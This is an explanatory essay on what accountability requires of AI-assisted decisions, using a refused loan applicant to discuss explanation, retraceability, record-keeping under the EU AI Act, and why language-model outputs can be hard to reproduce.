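# Explaining and Retracing AI Decisions: What Accountability Requires and What Humans Can Understand

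## What accountability asks of a decision-maker

Organisations use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, an insurance payment or release on bail. Explaining such a decision means saying why it came out as it did. Retracing it means establishing afterwards which steps, data and people produced it. Many lawyers, computer scientists and political theorists hold that nobody can properly answer for a decision that nobody can retrace or explain. Whether they are right depends on what answering for a decision involves.

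Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank feeds her income, debts and payment record into a scoring model. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains that many systems of this type compute a score and then compare it with a cut-off. She scores 612, the cut-off is 620, and the bank turns her down. People at the bank chose which facts about her to feed in. Somebody also set the cut-off, and a lower one admits more borrowers who will default while a higher one rejects more who would have repaid. But a learning algorithm, rather than anyone at the bank, produced the formula that turned her file into 612, by fitting it to the records of past borrowers.

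A rejected applicant can ask the bank why it refused her, and so can a financial regulator, the bank's own auditors, or a judge if she sues. They will want different things. The applicant wants to know whether her file contained a mistake and what would change the result. The regulator cares more about how the model treats whole groups of applicants, and the judge about whether the bank broke a duty it owed her. The bank's answer could concern her file, the formula, the cut-off, or its choice to use such a model at all. Even a perfect account of the formula would not explain why a manager set the cut-off eight points above her score.

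### A relation between an actor and a forum

Much of the writing on algorithmic accountability takes its definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Critics complained that the European Union had "accountability deficits", but Bovens thought the word "accountability" had become too vague to establish whether it did. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) therefore defines it more narrowly, as a social relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

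Giving an account usually has three stages. The actor first tells the forum what it did and, if something has gone wrong, explains and justifies its conduct. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum judges the conduct. Scholars had disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include possible sanctions. Bovens included them, because without that possibility the actor is merely volunteering information. He preferred the word "consequences", however, because some forums cannot impose sanctions themselves. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but still secures redress, and an audit office that exposes waste leaves it to parliament to act.

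Under this definition, a bank that publishes its model's documentation on a website has not yet answered to anyone. Bovens makes the same point about open government, which he considers a very important prerequisite for accountability but not a substitute for it, because publication need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. The refused applicant is a weak forum under this definition, since she can question the bank but can impose very little on it. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on assessing algorithmic systems, responds to this kind of weakness by adding a third party. It proposes a triad of actor, forum and public, in which the forum is typically a regulator, the public consists of people with a common interest in the system's harms, and courts often arbitrate.

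Other definitions would place different obligations on the bank. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares several, including one that the political scientist Staffan Lindberg distilled from the social-science literature. Lindberg's definition gives the forum a right to sanction an actor for failing to inform or explain, which he separates from any right to sanction the actor for what it did. A bank that candidly described a discriminatory rule would therefore have met its obligation under Lindberg's definition, even if the law then punished it, while under Bovens's it could still face consequences for what it disclosed. Lindberg also requires a standard for judging conduct, which is easy to overlook in discussions of AI. A regulator who learns that an applicant's postcode lowered her score by forty points cannot judge the bank until some rule settles whether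 postcodes may count.

Explaining and justifying are therefore separate tasks, although Bovens's definition joins them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who describes accountability as "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", and then applying standards to the conduct and to the reasons given for it. Records can establish the facts, and an explanation of the score helps with causality. People at the bank have to provide the justification, because the scoring formula doesn't determine whether the bank should have used it.

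Kacianka and Pretschner argue that causality is the one element common to all definitions of accountability, and they distinguish prospective from retrospective reasoning about it. A prospective model might show that texting at the wheel raises the chance of an accident. A forum usually wants a definite answer to a retrospective question, such as whether Alice caused this crash. The applicant also needs a retrospective answer, because learning that high debt generally lowers scores does little to help her if her own debt made no difference to her score of 612.

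### Disclosure, retraceability, interpretability and explanation

People who call for "transparent" or "explainable" AI may want any of four things, and a bank could provide one while withholding the rest.

Disclosure means handing over information about the system, such as its code, training data or error rates. Even complete disclosure can be useless. Kacianka and Pretschner repeat Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's point that transparency doesn't produce accountability if nobody who receives the information understands it.

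Retraceability is the ability to reconstruct how a particular decision came about, and it depends on records. If the bank stored the applicant's file, the version of the model, the cut-off in force that day and the name of the officer who signed the refusal, an auditor can run the same version on the same file and check whether the score is again 612. This would expose a swapped file or an altered score, but it would not show why the file earns 612. Such records still have a place in Bovens's scheme, since *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that any record-keeping can support some form of accountability if the records help an actor give an account to a forum.

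Interpretability is a property of the model. A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its workings without a second tool. For example, a traditional credit scorecard assigns points for each attribute and adds them up, so a clerk can check the total by hand. A bank may still keep its scorecard secret, even though the model is interpretable.

An explanation answers a why-question for a particular person with a particular purpose. Kacianka and Pretschner borrow an example from Tim Miller, who has written on what the social sciences can teach AI researchers about explanation. A program that sorts creatures into spiders and beetles labels one a spider because it has eight legs instead of six. That reason is of some use to a person, while a printout of a neural network's weights would not be. An explanation does not require an interpretable model. Engineers can apply a separate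 method to an opaque model after it has given its output, and the method will produce something that reads like a reason. A forum that receives such a reason has to ask whether it is true to the model.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the person who needs its reasons cannot see or follow them. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) identifies three causes of opacity, with loan qualification and credit scoring among its examples. The first is secrecy, where companies and states deliberately keep some systems hidden. The second is technical illiteracy, where the code is open to inspection but the person concerned cannot read it. The third is machine learning itself, at the scale where it becomes useful. A learning algorithm adjusts a very large calculation until it performs well, and the result need not match the way people reason.

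If a bank keeps its model secret, a court can order it to open its files, and an applicant who cannot read code can bring an expert who can. Neither step helps much when the problem is the model's scale. In a model with four hundred inputs, the effect of the applicant's overdraft might depend on her rent, her years in her job and how often she has moved house. The engineer who built the model could print out every parameter and still be unable to explain the decision to her.

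In practice, the causes of opacity are hard for outsiders to tell apart. A lender that says its model is too complex to explain may simply be unwilling to show it, and a forum without access to the model cannot tell which is true. No one can establish how much of the opacity has other causes until the secrecy is removed.

### What MYCIN could show, and what learned models lost

AI researchers worked on explanation long before neural networks reached today's scale. The best-known early case is MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It used rules that its builders had acquired from specialists, rather than a learned formula. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there was strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*.

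MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the project, reports that Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp. The group noticed that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis then built the commands WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program displays the rule behind the question, marks which of its conditions already hold, and shows that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. A second WHY moves up a level and explains that the category matters because it narrows down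 the organism's identity. HOW explains how the program established a fact. When the physician asks about the result of the stain, the program replies that she supplied it herself, at question 11.

These explanations relied on a record that MYCIN built as it ran, called the history tree. It listed each goal, the rules the program had tried for it, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. MYCIN could therefore also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. The explanations drew on the same rules and records that had produced the advice, so nobody needed a second method to guess at the reasons. Someone who could retrace a consultation could largely explain it too.

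The retrospective concedes that MYCIN lacked "support knowledge", meaning the medical mechanisms that make a rule's conclusion follow from its conditions. A physician could find out that the program had used a rule about hospital infections, but not why the rule was sound. In Bovens's terms, MYCIN explained its conclusions but did not justify them. The program also misread questions, some of which could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

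The MYCIN retrospective argues that physicians must understand why a program's recommendation is appropriate, because they bear moral and legal responsibility for what they do. In a survey, 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. This shows what physicians said they wanted, but MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) suspect that its stand-alone design and the labour of maintaining its rules kept it out.

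Handcrafted systems like MYCIN could not learn, and they handled uncertainty only in primitive ways. Learned models improved on both counts but lost the readable trace. *Explainable AI* (Goebel, Chander et al., 2018) criticises neural networks for being unable to explain their decisions in a way that a human could understand and reconstruct. An engineer can still log every multiplication that a network performs on a loan application, which gives a more complete trace than MYCIN's. But no line of that log describes anything a loan officer would recognise, whereas MYCIN's steps described stains and bacteria.

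### Retracing and understanding

Between 2017 and 2019, Andreas Holzinger's group at the Medical University of Graz and colleagues elsewhere revived interest in readable traces. In *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) wrote that results must be retraceable on demand, though not everything has to be explained all the time. Retraceability helps with teaching and research and can help in court. When an AI system assists or even overrules medical professionals, they wrote, those professionals must still have a chance to understand and retrace how it reached its result.

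A year later, Katharina Holzinger, Mak and colleagues (2018) asked how machine learning results could serve as proof in court. They wanted people to ask whether anyone can explain how and why a result came about, rather than whether the results can be trusted. They argue that explanations are most needed where nobody can easily check the answer. A person can look at a photograph and confirm that it contains a weapon, but may not be able to check a finding of cancer with anything near certainty. They compare the situation with digital forensics, where new techniques assemble evidence from fragments scattered across a computer system, and they assert that no judge will rule on evidence from a process that is not controllable and transparent. They cite no ruling for this, so it is better read as a prediction. They also warn, more concretely, that if a model draws on data that its operator later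 has to delete under the European right to erasure, nobody may be able to reproduce its earlier results.

The group also admits that human experts often cannot explain their own decisions either, which weakens any simple contrast between people and machines. According to the 2017 paper, some experts are also unwilling to explain them. Courts and hospitals have long accepted this, which suggests that they rely on other safeguards as well.

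The most ambitious claim, made by Holzinger and colleagues in their 2019 paper, is that understanding and explaining are prerequisites for retraceability. This makes sense if retracing means following the reasons for a decision, as a physician could with MYCIN. It cannot be true if retracing means replaying the decision, because the auditor can get 612 a second time without understanding the formula. The same paper introduces "causability", a measure of how well an explanation gives an expert causal understanding, and expressly leaves open the question "What is principally understandable for a human?" Its provisional answer is that people directly understand text, images and other representations in up to three dimensions, but not abstract spaces with more. This looks too crude as a general test, because a scorecard with twelve attributes has twelve dimensions and the clerk can work through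 one with a pencil. The paper itself counts linear regression, which can take any number of inputs, among the models that are interpretable by design.

The refused applicant has two questions that are easily confused. The first is what the bank must explain. Under Bovens's definition, the bank must account for its conduct, which certainly includes choosing the model, testing it and setting the cut-off at 620. The definition does not settle whether the bank must also explain how the formula works. If it must, the second question is whether any human being could understand those workings, given enough time, teaching and tools, or whether the bank owes her an explanation that nobody can give.

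## Why explanation is thought necessary, and the case against

Many writers think the bank must answer for its own choices and also explain how its formula got from the applicant's file to a score of 612. Otherwise, they argue, nobody could hold the bank to account for refusing her. The usual reason, given in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), is that when an AI system causes harm, people must be able to trace its reasoning to diagnose the problem and assign responsibility.

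Researchers have seldom tested this. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, collected more than 100 publications that present explainable AI as indispensable to some goal. Twenty-three claimed that it helps to determine who is accountable but did not investigate the claim empirically, and only two others had done so. The case therefore rests mostly on argument, and the argument has three premises:

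- To judge a decision, a forum must know the grounds for it.
- To contest a decision, the affected person must know what to dispute.
- To assign fault, someone must find the step that went wrong.

Accountability requires an explanation of each decision only if nothing else can supply this knowledge. Sometimes something else can.

### Judging a decision

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examines when American law and social norms oblige people to explain their decisions. It identifies three requirements. The decision must affect someone other than the decision-maker. It must be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, usually because a remedy exists. And there must be some reason to suspect a mistake, for example because a lender never checked an applicant's credit report or treated two near-identical applicants differently. These requirements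 are matters of degree, so a serious injury can justify a demand for reasons even when the grounds for suspecting a mistake are fairly weak.

The refused applicant easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder because it requires a sign that something went wrong, and she may never find one if the bank tells her nothing. A rule that requires an explanation only when there is such a sign works best for people who can compare their cases with others.

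Doshi-Velez and colleagues also give examples in which the law does not require an explanation for a decision. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a poor design, whatever its reasons for choosing that design. No court can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness, even when much depends on the verdict. One justification is that public accountability could push jurors towards popular but legally incorrect verdicts. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, however, so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error.

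The premise about judging therefore holds only where the forum's standard concerns the grounds for a decision, as a ban on using race in lending does. The forum can apply a limit on how often a model may wrongly reject people without knowing those grounds, because a table of results is enough. Statistics can also reveal discrimination, for instance if a bank approves more men than women when other factors are equal. But, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, such evidence cannot settle blame or innocence in a particular decision. It would show that the bank's lending was biased, but not whether a particular woman was refused a loan because of that bias.

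### Contesting a decision

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on the affected person's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to adapt one's conduct to their rules. People need this ability to have a say in the rules, to plan ahead under them and to get mistakes corrected. She argues that the interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. One of her examples is IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced to evaluate teachers after it set out in 2009 to improve its schools. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

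One objection is that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is often easier to produce than an explanation. Vredenburgh tests this on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test, and every one rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. No employer had explained anything, so a single piece of evidence seems to have been enough.

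Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father and would never have complained. Someone who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. To dispute its use, she needs to know why the employer used it.

This is a good reply, but those reasons concern the employer's policy and would be the same for every applicant. Vredenburgh accepts this and argues that people do not usually need to know the motives behind a particular decision. She cites an Australian algorithm for detecting welfare overpayments, which assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or precarious work. Once campaigners publicised the general method, recipients could correct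 mistakes without learning how the algorithm had produced their own notice.

She therefore defends a right to a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, and to free experts who can help people use it. She adds that people cannot use an explanation to overturn a decision unless there is an appeals process. For decisions that distribute serious harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to comply.

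A high-level description works well for a rule as simple as the Australian one. The bank's model is harder to summarize because so many inputs interact, and a short summary may be wrong about the very applicant who relies on it. Vredenburgh admits that some processes allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and tolerates more abstraction when the stakes are lower or the decision hands out benefits. *No right to an explanation* rejects the right more broadly, arguing that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions.

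### Answering to the person affected

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, gives a different reason for explaining, based on two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle. A person must have enough control over what she does, and she must know what she is doing. Aristotle counts the instrument she uses among the things she can be ignorant of. A loan officer who relays a model's score without knowing how the model reached it is ignorant of her instrument, so she can't take full responsibility for refusing a loan.

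Coeckelbergh adds that responsibility is owed to somebody. If the applicant asks "Why?", the people who build and use the system owe her an answer, even if she doesn't plan to appeal. He thinks this duty falls on humans, and that explanations produced by software are only a way to help them meet it. He doesn't demand complete transparency, because people rarely give one another complete causal histories and instead select what the other person wants and needs to know.

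The officer could answer that the bank tested the model carefully and that applicants who score below 620 default too often. That is a reason to rely on the model, but the only fact it gives about the applicant is her score. Coeckelbergh evidently wants more, since one of his examples of the problem is a banker who cannot explain why an AI system recommends refusing credit to a particular person. His argument therefore applies to individual decisions, while Vredenburgh's mostly concerns the rules. But his argument assumes that people are owed reasons for their own sake, which a bank that sees explanation purely as a way to prevent errors need not accept.

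### Whether human deciders do any better

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects their argument after reconstructing it in two steps: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

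The first step has good support. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are notoriously inaccurate about the reasons for their own decisions, citing psychological research by Nisbett and Wilson (1977). Before a bank bought its model, a loan officer might have sincerely told an applicant that she was refused because of her debts, when her accent had more to do with it.

The second step is weaker. Even if loan officers give unreliable reasons, it doesn't follow that the bank should accept equally poor reasons for a model's decisions when it could reasonably get better ones. A flaw in a model also affects more people than one officer's prejudice does, because it recurs wherever the bank uses the model. Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher one.

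People and machines also fail in different ways, which further complicates the comparison. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a person can usually answer a question that nobody anticipated when she made the decision, though her answer may be inaccurate or shaped by social pressure. Engineers can design an AI system to store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, but they must plan for this in advance. The group recommended that, for now, AI systems should meet a standard of explanation similar to the one people currently meet. A lower standard would let decision-makers use AI to avoid accountability, and a higher one would make developers pay for explanations that the law does not require of people.

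The double-standard argument does refute one common belief, that accountability requires accurate access to what went on inside the decider. Forums have never had that access with people. They have relied on questioning, appeals and the fact that a human decider can lose her job. None of these checks works directly on a model, so the bank must still show that some person or procedure takes their place.

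### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

People who demand explanations in medicine want more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) opposes the view that trusting a computer's recommendation requires a justification grounded in causal knowledge of the domain. MYCIN's builders regretted that their program lacked this kind of justification.

London objects that doctors themselves often can't explain why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. They had good evidence that it worked, and patients would have gained little if doctors had waited to learn the mechanism. A hospital could similarly rely on an opaque diagnostic system if careful trials had shown it to be accurate. Insisting on an explanation might mean choosing a less accurate system, which would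 leave some patients worse off.

This argument is persuasive where everyone agrees on the goal and someone can measure success. In medicine, for example, the patient and the doctor both want the right diagnosis. But when someone applies for a loan, the bank wants to avoid losses and the applicant wants the money, and she can't tell from a low default rate whether the bank respected her rights. Success is also harder to measure, because the bank finds out whether its borrowers repay but never whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

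Even in medicine, the need for explanation depends largely on who acts on the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability. A radiologist who looks at the scan herself can sometimes catch a mistake without knowing why the software made it.

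Scott Robbins (2019) objects to requiring that all AI be explicable. He notes that Microsoft, Google, the World Economic Forum and draft EU ethics guidelines had all endorsed some form of this principle. He argues that the need for an explanation should depend on the particular decision rather than on the technology that makes it. A bank would not have to explain how its software sorts the post, but it would still owe an explanation to an applicant who was refused a loan, because the loan matters to her whether a person or a program decides.

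A more radical position is that the bank must justify using the model but never an individual output. It would present its tests, compare the model with the officers it replaced, and show that fewer creditworthy people now miss out. That could well justify the policy. But if the model is wrong about five applicants in every hundred, those five have a reason to accept the policy in advance but can't learn from the bank's evidence that the model was wrong about them. The position is much easier to defend if the bank also lets people appeal to someone who can change the result.

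### The responsibility gap

The premise about fault assumes that somebody is at fault. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this may not be true of learning machines. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine answers for what it does. But a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle, so Matthias concluded that holding them responsible would be wrong. He argued that society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

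Later writers have divided this gap into several. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. An explanation could help with some of these but not others. For example, a public agency might be able to explain a harmful decision fully even though none of its staff deserves blame for it.

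*From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* makes the most direct case that explanation can close the gap. A human who makes the final decision can be responsible for it only if she knows enough about what she is doing, so she needs an explanation of the system's recommendation. Suppose the loan officer thinks the applicant will repay and the model disagrees. Without the model's reasons, she can't tell whether it has picked up something she missed or failed to account for the applicant's new job, which she knows about. If she has the reasons, she can weigh them and take responsibility for the result.

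The argument works for the officer if the explanation accurately describes the model and she has time to use it. Coeckelbergh mentions automated anti-missile systems and high-frequency trading, where decisions come too quickly for anyone to ask why. An explanation after the event also doesn't give the designers the foresight that Matthias said they lacked. It may show them how to prevent the next mistake, though, and after that they could no longer claim ignorance.

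Others try to close the gap without explaining the model. One proposal is that a person of sufficiently high standing should accept responsibility in advance, and some makers of self-driving cars have pledged to answer for accidents their vehicles cause. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that neither the approach based on explainability or answerability nor the one based on human control has won much consensus among philosophers.

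Part of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility" to mean two things. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates responsibility as answerability, an obligation to give one's reasons, from responsibility as blameworthiness. A person may owe an answer for an outcome even when blaming her would be unfair, for instance because she could not reasonably have known about the problem. This distinction considerably weakens Matthias's conclusion. A manager who could not have predicted the score of 612 may not deserve blame for it, but she can still be asked why she put a system she couldn't predict in charge of people's loans, and she can answer that without understanding the formula.

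### When explanations move the blame

Explanations might also make accountability worse. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations can shift blame from a system's designers to the system itself or the people it decides about.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon sees blame as a response to the reasons behind what someone did. A system that gives reasons for its decisions can look like an agent that acted on them and can be blamed. Psychologists have also found that people assign more blame when they see an intention or an ability to prevent the harm, and an explanation may suggest both. Yet punishing a scoring model would be pointless, because it cannot suffer or pay compensation.

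An explanation could also shift blame to the applicant by telling her what would have changed the decision. Suppose the bank says she would have got the loan if her debts had been lower. Supporters of such counterfactual explanations hope to give people some control over future decisions, so if she applies again without reducing her debts, a second refusal can look like her fault. But that control may be illusory, since someone who learns that she lacks collateral may have no way to get any. The designers also decide what the explanation mentions, and they have an interest in leaving out their own choices. Lima and colleagues say less about users such as the loan officer, but note that these users may take blame away from designers because they are closer to the harm.

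It is uncertain how much of this happens in practice. Lima and colleagues rely on earlier experiments, which found, for example, that people blame an AI system that makes bail decisions about as much as a human judge. But people in those experiments blamed machines whether or not the decisions were explained, so the results do not establish that an explanation adds to the blame. A court could also ignore public opinion and hold the designers liable anyway. Lima and colleagues reply that laws that conflict with public opinion may hurt the adoption of useful systems, and that public opinion influences how governments regulate. The danger seems greatest where the forum is the public, which sees little besides the explanation. A court, by contrast, can order the bank to produce the minutes of the meeting that set the cut-off.

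They recommend deciding whether a system needs explanations before building it. They prefer interpretable models to post-hoc methods, because designers of interpretable models have to consider how the model works while they are building it. They also want records of human choices at every stage, and binding regulation so that designers cannot substitute explanations for it.

### Reasons for one decision and facts about the system

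Some purposes require the reasons for a single decision. An applicant who alleges that the bank refused her because of her ethnicity has to show that it affected her own case, since a disparity across thousands of applicants does not show whether she would have been refused anyway. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model needs to know what produced the low score. A court needs similar information to decide whether an engineer's carelessness caused a particular refusal.

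The applicant has to see her file to find an error in it, but she doesn't need anyone to explain the formula to her. Once the error is corrected, the bank can run the file through the model again to learn whether the result changes.

For other purposes, facts about the system are enough. A regulator deciding whether the bank may use the model needs to know the model's error rates, its results for different groups and how the bank tested it. Someone who plans to apply next year needs the general rules, provided they are accurate enough to act on. Where strict liability applies, an injured person needs to show that the product caused the injury, and the maker's reasons don't matter.

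## Retracing a decision from its records

A forum depends on records, whether it wants the reasons for one refusal or facts about the whole system. The bank's computer produced the score of 612 in less than a second, but people had made the choices behind it over years. An auditor must later reconstruct those choices from documents, logs and the memories of staff who may have left.

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. This is broader than retracing one decision. A log of every calculation would not be enough, because it would not record why the bank wanted the model. Kroll derived his requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, and found that the available tools do not fully meet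 them.

### What the bank would have to keep

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, set out in more detail what an organisation should record. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask at each stage who may later have to answer to whom. Applied to the refused applicant, their scheme gives roughly this list:

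| Record | What the bank keeps | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The model's stated purpose, the impact assessment, the supplier's contract | Whether the bank used the model for its intended purpose |
| Training data | The exact dataset, its origin, how developers filled gaps | Whether it contained borrowers like her |
| Model version | The parameters in use that day, with test results | Whether the tested model is the one that scored her |
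| Settings | The cut-off of 620, software and hardware details | Whether other applicants faced the same cut-off |
| Input | Her file as the model received it | Whether the data were wrong or belonged to someone else |
| Output | The score of 612 and the time | Whether the refusal matches the score |
| Human intervention | Who saw the score, what the screen showed, any override | Whether anyone really reviewed the case |
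| What followed | The refusal letter, any complaint or correction | Whether the bank acted on the right result |

Organisations often lack records of what people did and decided, because nobody thought a meeting or a rejected alternative was worth recording. Cobbe and colleagues call this unintentional gap "unwitting opacity". They also insist on recording how staff actually use a system, because practice tends to drift from procedure. For example, the bank's manual might require an officer to review every refusal close to the cut-off, while the log shows that she closed the applicant's file after four seconds.

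Suppliers can be another obstacle. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the third party that owned the system claimed intellectual property in it. A bank that buys its model therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to hand over information.

The scheme comes from English administrative law, under which courts usually review whether a public body followed a proper process, rather than whether its decision was right. The law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but it does require decision-makers to consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can check this without understanding the model's workings, by looking at which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on and what information it received in the particular case.

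That works well for an obviously improper input, such as an applicant's religion, but less well when a permitted input stands in for a forbidden one, as they acknowledge. The records would show that the model received the applicant's postcode, but not whether it used the postcode as a substitute for her ethnicity.

Keeping every record takes a great deal of storage, endangers the privacy of the people in the files and can make it hard for an investigator to find what is relevant. Kacianka and Pretschner suggest that engineers first draw up a causal model of the system, so they can leave out variables that cannot affect the outcome. But if the engineers wrongly assume that a variable has no effect, the investigator may lack a record she needs.

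### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes some of this record-keeping compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include most models that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

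Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, here the bank. Other law may set a different period, and financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records they already maintain under financial services law. Unless a longer period applies, an applicant who complains after eight months could find that the log of her case has been lawfully deleted.

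None of these articles requires the bank to be able to run a decision again. The details depend largely on technical standards. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging. Their European counterparts have been working on prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists by name, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

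### Running the decision again

With the right records, an auditor can replay the decision by running the same model on the same file. This should be easy for a simple scoring formula. If the replay gives 655 instead of a recorded 612, then the input, model, settings or recorded score is not what the bank claims.

The bank can't replay the decision if it no longer has the model. Suppose it retrained the model in March and overwrote the old version. The new version might give the applicant 631, enough to be accepted today, but the bank couldn't use that score to find out why she was refused in February. A bank that rents a model over the internet is at greater risk of losing access to the model, because it never had a copy of the parameters and the supplier can change or withdraw them.

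Deleted training data causes a different problem. Katharina Holzinger and colleagues' warning about the right to erasure applies mainly to rebuilding a model, since a finished scoring formula usually runs without its training data. If the bank has kept the formula but deleted the borrowers' records, an auditor can still reproduce the score of 612. But she can no longer retrain the model to confirm where the formula came from, or look for biased or mistaken records that may have shaped it. Some systems also look up stored examples or documents each time they produce an output, and deleting those can prevent her from reproducing the output too.

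Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they are often set to draw each token at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability. The computer generates these random choices from a starting number called the seed, so a developer who records the seed can in principle repeat them. She can also turn off the randomness so that the model always takes the most probable token. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random draw. The probabilities themselves may also change between runs.

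### When the order of addition matters

The probabilities can change because computers round numbers. Double precision, an ordinary format for computer arithmetic, holds about 16 significant decimal digits. Around 10¹⁶ it can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer has to round an odd one. As a result, the same three numbers can have two different sums:

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

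In the second line, the exact value of the bracket is −9,999,999,999,999,999. The format cannot represent this number, so the computer rounds it to −10¹⁶ and the 1 disappears.

Language models usually compute with much less precise numbers, so the order of addition can change less extreme sums too. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 and 1 and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

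Such a difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the model first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other run, on different equipment or settings, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model therefore wrote "have" instead of "know", and everything after it could change because each token depends on the ones before.

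To measure the effect, the researchers ran four language models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests the system processes together), always taking the most probable token. Accuracy varied most for a model trained to reason at length, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations on competition mathematics problems in BF16. In the 32-bit format, its accuracy did not vary at all. Models that wrote shorter answers varied less, by about 2 points on the same problems.

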